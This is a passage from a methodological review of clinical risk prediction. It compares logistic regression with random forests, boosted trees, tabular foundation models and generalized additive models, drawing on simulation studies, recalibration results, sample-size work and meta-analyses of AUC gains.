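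A small model with predictors chosen in advance avoids most of the first part of this objection. Anyone can recompute a risk on paper from eight familiar variables, and the intervals and tests keep their ordinary meaning because the variables were not selected using the data. This is the statistical version of logistic regression that Hu and colleagues describe. The vaccination example still applies, however, because a short list of predictors is more likely than a long one to omit old age or immune deficiency.

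Keeping the model small and linear may also reduce accuracy. Westreich and Greenland observe that researchers who want a simple table may avoid splines, which fit a curved relationship with several joined pieces. A spline for age puts three or four coefficients in the table, and none can be interpreted alone. The stronger baseline that Wolfrath and colleagues recommend is therefore harder to read row by row than the weak baseline it replaces. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting comparisons between specific values instead, such as a pack-a-day smoker against a nonsmoker. For the spline, researchers could plot predicted risk against age for a few typical patients, which clinicians may well find easier to question than a column of odds ratios.

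## Simulations in which the true risk is known

A spline or an interaction makes a coefficient table harder to read, so researchers need to know how much it improves the predicted risks. They can learn this only partly from patient data, which show whether each patient had the outcome but not how probable it was. A patient who dies after a model predicted a risk of 20% may have had a true risk of 20% or 60%. Grouping similar patients helps, but the groups have to be large. Among 100 patients who each have a true risk of 20%, the number of deaths can easily vary between 12 and 28 by chance.

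In a simulation, the researcher chooses a formula for the true risk, generates artificial patients, and draws each patient's outcome at random with the probability the formula gives. The researcher then fits the competing models to the patients' characteristics and outcomes, without the true risks, and compares the predicted risks with the true ones. Repeating this with hundreds of new samples also shows how much a result depends on the particular patients sampled, which a single hospital dataset cannot show.

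### A missed interaction

Some errors of logistic regression can be demonstrated without random samples. Suppose two risk factors divide a population into four equal groups. Patients with both factors have a true risk of 40%, and everyone else has a true risk of 5%.

| Risk factors present | True risk | Predicted without interaction | Predicted with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
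| First only | 5% | 8.5% | 5% |
| Second only | 5% | 8.5% | 5% |
| Both | 40% | 36.5% | 40% |

Without an interaction term, the model adds the same amount to the log odds for the first factor whether or not the second is present. Both coefficients are about 1.82, an odds ratio of 6.2, even though neither factor raises the risk by itself. Every predicted risk is wrong by about 3.5 percentage points, and the prediction for patients with neither factor is less than a third of their true risk. Maximum likelihood estimates approach these coefficients as the sample grows, so collecting more patients does not remove the error.

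Common checks do not reveal the missing interaction. Among patients with either factor, the average predicted risk is 22.5%, which matches the true average. The AUC is 0.78 with or without the interaction, because the simpler model's only ranking errors are between patients whose true risks are equal. A calibration plot would reveal the omission here, since patients with a predicted risk of 1.5% have the outcome 5% of the time. In the study of cardiac referrals, the regression without an interaction made the same kind of error by assigning part of black women's disadvantage to black men and white women.

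Adding the product of the two factors as a predictor makes the predictions exact. The product equals 1 only for patients who have both factors, and the fitted coefficients are 0 for each factor and 2.54 for the product. But a clinician can no longer read the table one row at a time. The row for the first factor now applies only to patients without the second, and someone who reads it alone would conclude that the factor is harmless. The researcher also has to know which product to add. Ten predictors form 45 pairs, and testing them all brings back the problems of selecting terms by significance.

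### Curved effects and splines

Splines are the matching repair for a predictor whose effect is not a straight line on the log-odds scale. In a restricted cubic spline, the researcher picks a few values of the predictor, called knots. The fitted curve consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the knots, with straight lines beyond the outermost ones, where data are sparse. With three knots t₁ < t₂ < t₃, the regression needs only one term in addition to x itself:

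x′ = [(x − t₁)₊³ − (x − t₂)₊³ (t₃ − t₁)/(t₃ − t₂) + (x − t₃)₊³ (t₂ − t₁)/(t₃ − t₂)] / (t₃ − t₁)²

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. A coefficient of zero for x′ gives back the straight line.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, give the coefficients of an ovarian cancer model with and without splines. Without splines, the proportion of solid tissue in the tumour has a coefficient of 2.26, so the odds of cancer are 9.6 times as high for an entirely solid tumour as for one with no solid tissue. With a three-knot spline, it has two coefficients, 4.64 and −3.73. Because the first is positive and the second negative, the log odds rise steeply at first and then more slowly. To find the odds ratio between two particular tumours, a reader also needs the knot positions and the formula above, or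 a plot.

### Foundation models against logistic regression

With flexible learners, researchers do not have to search for nonlinear effects and interactions themselves. The newest are tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. They take the development data as a prompt, without being fitted to them, and return a risk for each new patient. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of these models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with logistic regression in a simulation whose protocol was public before the main run.

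The reference model was Firth logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC). Firth's penalty keeps coefficients finite even when nobody in a small group has the outcome. The correction then resets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. The model had one linear term per predictor and no interactions.

Ebrahim built 48 core scenarios from four shapes of the true risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four development sample sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). The true log odds were a weighted sum of eight predictors in the first shape, that sum plus curved terms in the second, and that sum plus interactions in the third. The fourth used an asymmetric alternative to the logistic function. FLIC's formula was therefore correct in only a quarter of these scenarios. Ten more scenarios added difficulties such as 22 irrelevant predictors.

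The main measure of error was the average distance between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients who receive that prediction. Ebrahim called two models equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference in their errors lay within one percentage point of zero, or within 0.3 points at the 3% event rate. These margins are so wide that the true risks, entered as a model's predictions, counted as only equivalent to FLIC in 12 of the 48 core scenarios.

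By this standard, Ebrahim found few differences from FLIC. TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each matched it in 44 of the 48 core scenarios. In the remaining four, TabPFN-3.5 did better, while Mitra-v2 did better in two and had no clear result in the other two. TabICLv2 matched FLIC in 40 scenarios, did better in four and did worse in four. Every scenario in which a model did better than FLIC had 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. The scenarios in which TabICLv2 did worse had the same event rate but 3,000 patients.

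FLIC may have handled the interactions poorly even though the average error was similar. The measure averages over everyone with the same predicted risk, so overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others. Ebrahim notes that a missed interaction causes this kind of misfit and that recalibration cannot repair it.

The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. A slope of 0.75 means that if one patient's predicted log odds are 2 higher than another's, the true log odds are only 1.5 higher. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median slope was 0.72 to 0.75, depending on the shape of the true risk. Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3.5 were closer to the ideal value of 1, although TabPFN-3.5's predictions tended to be slightly too modest. Across the core scenarios, each foundation model's slope was equivalent to FLIC's in 36 or 37 scenarios and better in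 4. The comparison was inconclusive in the rest.

Ebrahim then drew 1,000 designs at random, with 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors and event rates of 2% to 40%. The foundation models did much better here. TabICLv2 had an error more than one percentage point lower than FLIC's in 25% of designs and Mitra-v2 did in 38%, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. None of the three had an error more than one percentage point higher than FLIC's in any design. Most of the gains came in small samples with many predictors.

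The results from the random designs and the core scenarios often disagree. Each random design had only one sample, so Ebrahim fitted a smooth model across all the designs to estimate the differences. When applied to the 48 core scenarios, the model agreed with the direct results in only 12 to 15. It predicted larger gains for the foundation models at 200 patients, and small losses at 3,000 that the direct comparison did not show. The protocol treats the random designs as the more general result, and they do cover more situations. Every core scenario has eight predictors, so the core results are of little use for predicting what would happen in a study with 25.

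Part of the advantage may also be specific to the comparison with FLIC, whose penalty is mild. A ridge (L2) penalty shrinks coefficients more strongly and is the usual choice when there are many predictors and few patients. The fair conclusion is that a foundation model outperforms plain logistic regression in small datasets with many predictors, but that a well-penalized regression might close some of the gap.

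Every method performed poorly in absolute terms. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the truth (for example, a slope between 0.9 and 1.1). The table gives the share of samples of 3,000 patients that produced such a model, with ranges covering the four shapes of the true risk.

| Model | 3% event rate | 10% event rate | 30% event rate |
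|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 | 35% to 50% | 63% to 78% | 75% to 83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1% to 3% | 8% to 13% | 29% to 39% |

At event rates of 3% and 10%, no method was weakly calibrated in 80% of samples at any sample size, even logistic regression with exactly the right formula. TabICLv2's low figures come largely from its default temperature of 0.9. It divides the log odds by this number, which makes every prediction more extreme. With the temperature set to 1.0, it was weakly calibrated in 62% to 71% of samples at the 10% event rate.

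### Recalibration on local patients

A hospital can correct some of these errors with logistic recalibration. It fits a new logistic regression on its own patients, with the log odds of the old prediction as the only predictor, and uses the intercept and slope to adjust every risk. After Ebrahim recalibrated FLIC and the foundation models on 500 simulated local patients, each foundation model was equivalent to FLIC in every scenario where it ran.

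Recalibration helped most when the original model was poor. With 200 development patients and a 3% event rate, it cut FLIC's average error from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points when the true risk had the linear shape. It made predictions worse when the local sample was too small. For TabPFN-3.5 developed on 500 patients at a 10% event rate, recalibrating on 100 patients raised the error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Recalibrating on 500 patients also did harm when the original sample was large and came from the same population, because it replaced a good estimate with a noisier one.

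The benefit of recalibration was clearest in real data, where the event rate differed between populations. In the International Stroke Trial, 80% of British patients were dead or dependent after six months, compared with 55% elsewhere. Models developed on the British patients were wrong by an average of 20 to 22 points in the other countries, whatever the method. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced this error to 1.4 to 2.3 points for FLIC and the foundation models. Ebrahim labels the real-data results exploratory because they departed from the protocol.

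Ebrahim also tested a rule that recalibrates a model if a statistical test finds miscalibration, then flags it if a second test still finds miscalibration. The flags were correct about 87% of the time. But only about half of the models that were recalibrated and not flagged were adequately calibrated, so passing the second test is weak evidence of adequate calibration.

### Sample size and the stability of predictions

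An older simulation explains why logistic regression remained in use for small clinical datasets. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) started with three groups of patients, one with head and neck cancer, one with traumatic brain injury and one with minor head injury. They copied the records to make larger populations, generated new outcomes and fitted five methods to samples of increasing size. They then measured optimism, the amount by which a model's AUC in its own development data exceeds its AUC in other patients.

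For the brain-injury patients, logistic regression needed 18 to 23 events per predictor to bring optimism below 0.01. Random forests needed 163, and reached that level only when another forest had generated the outcomes. For the cancer patients, logistic regression needed 55 to 127 and forests needed 850. The three datasets had little nonlinearity, and van der Ploeg and colleagues used default settings, so these figures are a poor guide to how many events per predictor a carefully tuned forest would need today.

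AUC can stabilise at a much smaller sample size than individual predicted risks do. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated developing a model to predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, 68% of whom have a complication. They repeated the process 1,000 times for each method and sample size. The interval width in the table is the width of the range that contains 95% of one woman's predicted risks across the repetitions, averaged over women.

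| Method | Mean slope, 75 patients | Interval width, 75 patients | Mean slope, 456 patients | Interval width, 456 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.45 | 66 points | 0.89 | 25 points |
| Ridge | 1.80 | 42 points | 1.10 | 22 points |
| LASSO | 0.95 | 47 points | 0.99 | 24 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 | 42 points | 1.63 | 21 points |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 | 57 points | 0.62 | 52 points |
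| Boosted trees | 0.18 | 88 points | 0.22 | 88 points |

A standard formula recommends at least 456 patients for this model, aiming for an average slope of 0.9. Unpenalized regression came close to that average, but only 36% of its samples gave a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. Penalties improve the average slope but do less to ensure a good slope in any one study. With 75 patients, the LASSO's average slope was nearly ideal, but slopes in individual samples ranged from 0 to 3.18. Stability alone is also not enough. With 456 patients, the shallow forest had the narrowest intervals in the table, but its predicted risks were far too close to the average.

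The comparison favors regression because the true risk followed a logistic formula with the same nine predictors and because the boosted trees had a fixed depth of 15, which encourages overfitting. The regression results are more informative because they show how much instability remains when the formula is right. Riley and colleagues add that the uncertainty may differ between ethnic groups, and that making predictions stable for every group may take a larger sample than achieving good average calibration.

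*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) proposes choosing a sample size that gives an 80% chance of acceptable performance, rather than one that gives acceptable performance on average. The 80% criterion requires substantially more patients for models with fewer than about 10 predictors and roughly the same number for models with 10 to 30.

Adding terms to a regression makes its predictions less stable. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, generated outcomes from a logistic formula with five predictors and refitted each model on 100 samples of 500 patients. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points with plain logistic regression, 41 points when the regression also had the squares and products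 of all five predictors, and 49 points with a neural network with two hidden layers. Average accuracy was 72% or 73% for all three. With 5,000 patients the spans fell to 8, 13 and 15 points, so a large study can include extra terms that would make predictions too unstable in a small one. Adding one interaction for a clinical reason also increases instability much less than adding every product.

Neural network predictions also vary with the random seed used in training. When the networks were retrained on the same 500 patients with different seeds, the larger network's predictions had a span of 14 points. Logistic regression fitted by a standard algorithm gives the same predictions every time it is fitted to the same data. At this sample size, the effect of the seed was only a little over a quarter as large as that of drawing a new sample, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable.

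Training on more patients reduces only some of the uncertainty about an individual's risk. Barreñada and colleagues fitted 59,400 ovarian cancer models at each of three sample sizes and applied them to the same 100 women. They varied the method, the treatment of continuous predictors, the definition of tumour size, the handling of missing values and the hospital that supplied the data. They generated the large training sets to mimic real patients and measured only how far the predictions disagreed, so the study did not test the predictions against known true risks.

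When only the sample changed, the 95% range of a woman's predicted risk under logistic regression averaged 22 percentage points with 400 patients and 4 points with 10,000. For random forests, it fell only from 26 to 17 points. When everything varied, the range was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 points with 10,000, although the average AUC stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. Much of this range reflects choices that a coefficient table and its confidence intervals leave out. Across 27 ways of fitting a logistic regression to the same 10,000 patients, predictions for the same woman still differed by 11 points on average. Some of these ways, such as splitting age at the median, are poor practice, but published studies use them too.

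### How the data-generating formula affects the result

van der Ploeg and colleagues used each of their five methods in turn to generate the outcomes, and found that a method usually did best on outcomes of its own making, which they called a "home advantage". In the cancer data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 and the random forest 0.78 when a logistic regression had generated the outcomes. When a forest had generated them, the forest had 0.93 and logistic regression 0.88. The forest's lead is probably too large, because copies of the same patient could appear in both the development and the validation data, which rewards a method that can memorize individuals.

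Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), in *Predictive performance of machine and statistical learning methods*, also studied how the data-generating process affects the comparison. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* recommends considering this effect and describes a design with six methods and six ways of generating outcomes, one based on each method. This design prevents a researcher from favoring one method through the choice of data-generating process, but it does not show which of the six processes most resembles the one behind hospital data. Ebrahim's random designs have the same limitation, because the ranges Ebrahim chose determine how often strong interactions occur. Only patient data can show how often clinical predictors interact strongly enough to matter, so meta-analyses of comparisons on such data are also needed.

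Simulated predictors are also tidier than real ones. To test whether this matters, Ebrahim kept the recorded characteristics of real patients and simulated only the outcomes, using a logistic formula with one added curve and one added interaction. In data from CRASH-2, a trial in bleeding trauma patients, FLIC's median slope with 3,000 patients was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the main simulation. TabPFN-3.5 stayed between 0.97 and 1.08 across the three datasets, though with only 50 repetitions at each sample size. Logistic regression may therefore be more prone to extreme predictions on real patients than in the 48 core scenarios.

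## Comparisons with flexible learners on patient data

On patient data, researchers can check predictions only against recorded outcomes, and they usually compare models by AUC. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, reviewed 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that predicted a yes-or-no outcome with both logistic regression (penalized or not) and a flexible learner such as a random forest, a neural network or a single decision tree. Most of the studies were small, with medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor.

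They extracted 282 pairs of AUCs from 58 of these studies and checked each pair for five possible sources of bias. One was faulty or poorly described validation. The others were differences in how researchers prepared the data for the two methods, such as offering them different candidate predictors or cutting age into categories for only one. In the 145 pairs that passed all five checks, the average difference in logit(AUC) was 0.00 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the other 137, it was 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) in favor of the flexible learners.

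The logit of an AUC is log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), the same transformation that logistic regression applies to a probability. Analysts use it because AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.03 is harder to achieve at 0.95 than at 0.70. If a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, its logit is 1.10. Adding 0.34 gives 1.44, which is an AUC of 0.81. The same addition raises an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.93. For the low-risk pairs, the interval corresponds to AUCs between 0.71 and 0.78 for a flexible learner when logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75. The result therefore rules out a large average advantage but is compatible with a gain of 0.03.

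The most common problem was validation, which was unclear or potentially biased for at least one method in 48 of the 71 studies. Often the researchers had tuned the model or selected predictors on all the data, including the patients later used for testing. This inflates measured performance most for the method that adapts most closely to the data, usually the flexible one. It probably accounts for much of the 0.34 difference, although the comparisons at low and high risk of bias also came from partly different diseases and datasets.

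### Handicaps on both sides

The five checks did not assess the quality of the logistic regression models. Only seven of the 71 studies examined nonlinear relationships in these models, 20 cut some or all continuous predictors into categories, and 63 did not mention interactions. Most of the studies therefore probably compared the flexible learners with the weak baseline that Wolfrath and colleagues warn about. The flexible learners still did no better on average in the low-risk pairs, which makes the result more favorable to logistic regression than it first appears.

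The flexible learners were also at a disadvantage. For the most common ones, at least half of the studies did not explain how they chose the settings. The average also includes single decision trees, which 30 studies used and which performed worse than the other flexible methods. Eight events per predictor is far below the number at which random forests became stable in the simulations of van der Ploeg and colleagues. The review is good evidence that the choice of method made little difference to how well a model ranked patients when studies had about a thousand patients and followed the ordinary practice of 2016 and 2017. It is weaker evidence about a well-tuned boosted model developed on 50,000 patients.

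Hu and colleagues object that the conclusion concerns only AUC. Of the 71 studies, 56 did not address calibration, and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions. They also note that the analysis did not examine whether sample size, the number of predictors or tuning explained why some comparisons favored one method. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that answering the question requires experiments that vary these conditions on the same datasets.

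### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews of single conditions tend to find that flexible learners perform slightly better than logistic regression fitted to the same patients. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found a difference in logit(AUC) of 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), or about 0.02 in AUC. None of the 28 studies in the wider review assessed calibration.

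*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these reviews, covers 90 studies of preterm birth, stillbirth and babies who are small for their gestational age. Of these, 48 reported AUCs for both kinds of model. The median gain in AUC from the flexible learner was 0.01 for both preterm birth and small babies and 0.02 for stillbirth, and only the gain for stillbirth was statistically significant (P = 0.03). In an exploratory meta-analysis of the same studies, however, the pooled gain was significant for preterm birth, at 0.03 (0.01 to 0.06), but not for stillbirth, at 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.22). The claim that flexible learners help specifically with stillbirth is therefore weakly supported, because there are few stillbirth studies and the results depend heavily on the method of summary.

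Both reviews also take the best flexible learner from each study, and researchers usually try several. Suppose five learners are equally accurate and chance shifts each measured AUC independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the five will appear about 0.012 better than it is. The shifts are smaller and less independent when all the models are tested on the same large dataset, but a median gain of 0.01 could easily arise this way. Zhang and colleagues rated the evaluation in all 90 studies at high risk of bias. Some models used birth weight or the method of delivery, which are still unknown when a prediction would be useful.

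Machine learning shows larger gains when the comparator is an old score. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies of obstructive coronary artery disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict blood flow to the heart. Machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.13). However, the comparators were mostly published scores, such as Diamond–Forrester and Framingham, that other researchers had developed on other patients, and one study used a panel of expert readers. In two of the 12 studies, the winning "machine learning" model was a logistic regression.

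*Developing machine learning models to improve cardiovascular risk prediction* compared the Framingham score with newly fitted models in a cohort of people with and without HIV. The Framingham score had an AUC of 0.661, a newly fitted logistic regression had 0.701, and a random forest and a neural network each had 0.707. Refitting thus accounts for 0.040 of the total gain of 0.046, and flexibility for the remaining 0.006. When the researchers trained only on the patients with HIV, the forest stayed at 0.707 while logistic regression fell to 0.643, so the simpler method does not always perform better with fewer patients.

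*Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* found a gain of 0.04, but the comparator in three of its five studies was TNM staging, which classifies a cancer by its size and spread. The table below groups the reviews by comparator. The values in its first two rows are converted from logit differences, assuming an AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression.

| Review | Comparator | Gain in AUC from flexible learners |
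|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues, low-risk pairs | Logistic regression, same data | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) |
| Obesity | Logistic regression, same data | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
| Zhang and colleagues, preterm birth | Logistic regression, same data | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.06) |
| Gastric cancer survival | Mostly TNM staging | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.07) |
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly older scores | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |

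Other reviews average each method's AUCs across different studies, and in several the average is much higher for machine learning. For ischaemic stroke, *Predictive performance of machine learning models* (2026) reports 0.85 for random forests and 0.75 for logistic regression. For cognitive impairment after a stroke, *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* reports 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for regression. For anastomotic leak after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports 0.85 for machine learning and 0.78 for regression, but from only two machine-learning studies and four regression studies. Regression sometimes has the higher average, as in *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which reports 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine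 learning, with machine-learning models ranging from 0.65 to 0.98.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) puts typical published AUCs at 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees. These averages are weak evidence about the methods themselves because, as the paper explains, the disease, sample size, predictors and validation also vary between studies. If teams with richer hospital databases tend to choose boosted trees, the average for trees will be higher partly because of the data. Comparisons on the same patients avoid this problem and show much smaller differences.

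### Tabular foundation models on clinical data

Most studies in these reviews predate tabular foundation models. In Ebrahim's simulation, these models outperformed a lightly penalized logistic regression mainly in small samples with many predictors. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*. They used eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China, with 289 to 1,741 patients each. They compared ten methods by repeated cross-validation and tuned the logistic regression's penalty. TabPFN had the highest AUC on five datasets. The table shows results for four of the eight datasets. CatBoost is a form of boosted trees.

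| Task and predictors | Patients | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stroke, laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Unexplained stroke, heart ultrasound measurements | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| Adenomyosis (a disease of the womb), laboratory tests | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Deep vein thrombosis in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

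The two stroke datasets are about the same size, yet flexible learners gained 0.05 with one set of predictors and nothing with the other. Both high and low laboratory values often signal higher risk, as with body temperature, so adding curved terms to the logistic regression might have closed part of the gap. Flexibility also did not guarantee accuracy. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, had an AUC of 0.35 on the first dataset, which is worse than guessing.

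*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* also reports a large gain in a small sample, with an AUC of 0.822 for TabPFN and 0.728 for logistic regression on the same ten predictors. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.182 for TabPFN and 0.221 for logistic regression. A model that gave every patient a risk of 50% would score 0.25, so logistic regression was not much better.

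The results are less impressive against other flexible learners. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. This is a severe test because TabPFN was compared with whichever older method had done best on each task. The paper also lists 21 earlier clinical comparisons, of which seven favored TabPFN, seven favored older methods and seven had mixed results.

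Logistic regression was among the twelve older methods and was never the best. Boosted trees came first on eleven tasks and a random forest on the remaining one. This is evidence against the methods being interchangeable, because if they were equally good, logistic regression would probably have come first at least once by chance. But a method can come first by a small margin, and the gains in the table above range from zero to 0.08.

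### Images, text and many predictors

Flexible learners have the clearest advantage when the data are not a table of meaningful variables. A logistic regression fitted to a raw scan would have one coefficient for each pixel, but a tumour can appear anywhere, so no single pixel has a stable relationship to the diagnosis. Words in a clinical note have the same problem, since "pain" means something different after "no". Neural networks learn to combine pixels or words into useful features before weighing them. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior on images and text, and also credit it with an advantage on signals and detailed measurements over time.

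Another factor is how much of the outcome the data determine. An image of a handwritten digit nearly always shows which digit it is, but two patients with identical records may have different outcomes because of events that nobody recorded. No method can predict that difference from the records. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that flexible learners do best where the signal is strong relative to the noise, which is often not the case in clinical prediction.

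Logistic regression can still be useful with images once they have been reduced to a few features. *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* compared ten methods for recognizing malignant thickening of the womb lining. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.906 in both the training and the test patients. Boosted trees and random forests had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 in the training patients but only 0.87 to 0.89 in the test patients, so they had overfitted. The flexible part of such a design is the feature extraction, and the regression only combines the extracted features.

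A large sample does not guarantee a large gain from flexible learners. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of cardiac surgery, describes a comparison in more than 220,000 adults. Boosted trees and random forests had an AUC of about 0.83 for death in hospital, and EuroSCORE II, an established score based on logistic regression, had about 0.82. Surgeons and statisticians have spent decades identifying the main risk factors for these deaths, which leaves less for an algorithm to find. In the 2019 review, long lists of predictors did not favor flexible learners either. Across its 23 comparisons with over 100 predictors, the median AUC difference was −0.005, slightly in favor of logistic regression, though all 23 were at high risk of bias.

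### Generalized additive models

Hospital readmission is a task where large numbers of patients and predictors did go together with a clear gain. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted readmission within 30 days from hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of attributes. They also predicted death from pneumonia, with 46 predictors and 14,199 patients, of whom they kept 4,352 for testing. Their interest was in generalized additive models, which replace each straight-line term of logistic regression with a curve:

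log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. The curves can be splines, but Caruana and colleagues built them from many small decision trees, each using one predictor. Their extended version, GA2M, then searches the residuals for pairs of predictors that interact. The pneumonia data had 1,035 possible pairs, and cross-validation selected ten.

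| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

GA2M's AUC was 0.014 higher than logistic regression's for pneumonia and 0.031 higher for readmission. Most of each gain came from the curves fitted to individual variables, since the additive model without pairwise terms achieved about three quarters of the pneumonia gain and nearly nine tenths of the readmission gain. The pneumonia differences are small compared with the sampling error. The test set had about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01, although the difference between two models on the same patients is more precise.

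A clinician reads an additive model from its graphs. The height of each curve at the patient's value is the amount that the predictor adds to the log odds. In the pneumonia model, the age curve rises from −0.25 below age 50 to about 0.35 at age 85, so an 85-year-old's odds of death are e^0.6, or about 1.8, times those of an otherwise identical patient under 50, apart from interactions. Each interaction appears as a heat map. An expert can also edit a curve that looks wrong, such as the one that made asthma seem protective.

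The graph for heart rate showed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A straight-line term would treat patients with a 0 as having slower hearts than the sickest patients with a recorded rate of 10. Adding a separate indicator for "not measured" to an ordinary logistic regression would solve much of this. Some of the additive model's lead may therefore come from using flexible curves to fit poorly coded predictors that a straight line cannot fit.

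Additive models are in some ways harder to read than a small logistic regression. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, so nobody could compute a risk from it on paper, and a readmission model with thousands of attributes is too large to inspect in full. A curve also has no single odds ratio. Caruana and colleagues draw error bars by refitting the model on resampled patients, and call them "pseudo-errorbars" because they are not proper confidence intervals. Additive models also need enough data to determine the curves. In Ebrahim's simulation, an additive model fitted to 200 patients had larger errors than any other method.

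### Rudin's argument and the evidence against it

Caruana and colleagues open their paper by stating that researchers must often trade accuracy for intelligibility, and that logistic regression is often significantly less accurate than boosted trees or neural networks. Their background section gives an example from the 1990s in which a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on another pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

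Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She holds that for structured data with meaningful variables, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after preprocessing. She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of a readable model, which is that analysts can see what is wrong, correct the data and refit the model. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while repeated interpretation and reprocessing produced significant improvements. The heart-rate curve is a medical example of an error that analysts can find this way.

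Rudin's best-known comparison does not show that simple rules can match boosted trees. In it, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. But by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm. She does cite other work in which standard and interpretable machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well.

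The tests by Wu and colleagues and Shaktah and colleagues are evidence against a strong version of Rudin's claim, that logistic regression itself matches flexible learners on any tabular clinical dataset. A gap of 0.08 for thrombosis is not negligible. But Rudin claims only that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not necessary, and she counts rule lists, scoring systems and additive models as interpretable. Neither test included an additive model, so they show that a linear baseline is sometimes less accurate, but not that interpretable models in general are. The results of Caruana and colleagues suggest that on some tabular clinical datasets, using an interpretable model sacrifices almost no accuracy.

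Rudin concedes that building an accurate interpretable model takes effort and domain expertise, and that finding the best short rule list or scoring system is computationally hard. She argues that the analyst's time is worth spending to avoid a flawed decision about a patient or a prisoner. Her reliance on preprocessing is more of a problem for logistic regression, given Lipton's objection to heavily processed inputs.

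Rudin also proposes requiring organizations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Clinical researchers who include a logistic regression baseline already do part of this. Including an additive model as well would show how much of a flexible learner's lead comes from curves that a clinician could inspect.

### When a small gain changes decisions

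An AUC gain of 0.01 means the model ranks one more pair of patients correctly in every 100. The gain improves care only if it moves patients across the threshold at which clinicians act. Better ranking among patients who are all far below that threshold raises the AUC without changing anyone's treatment.

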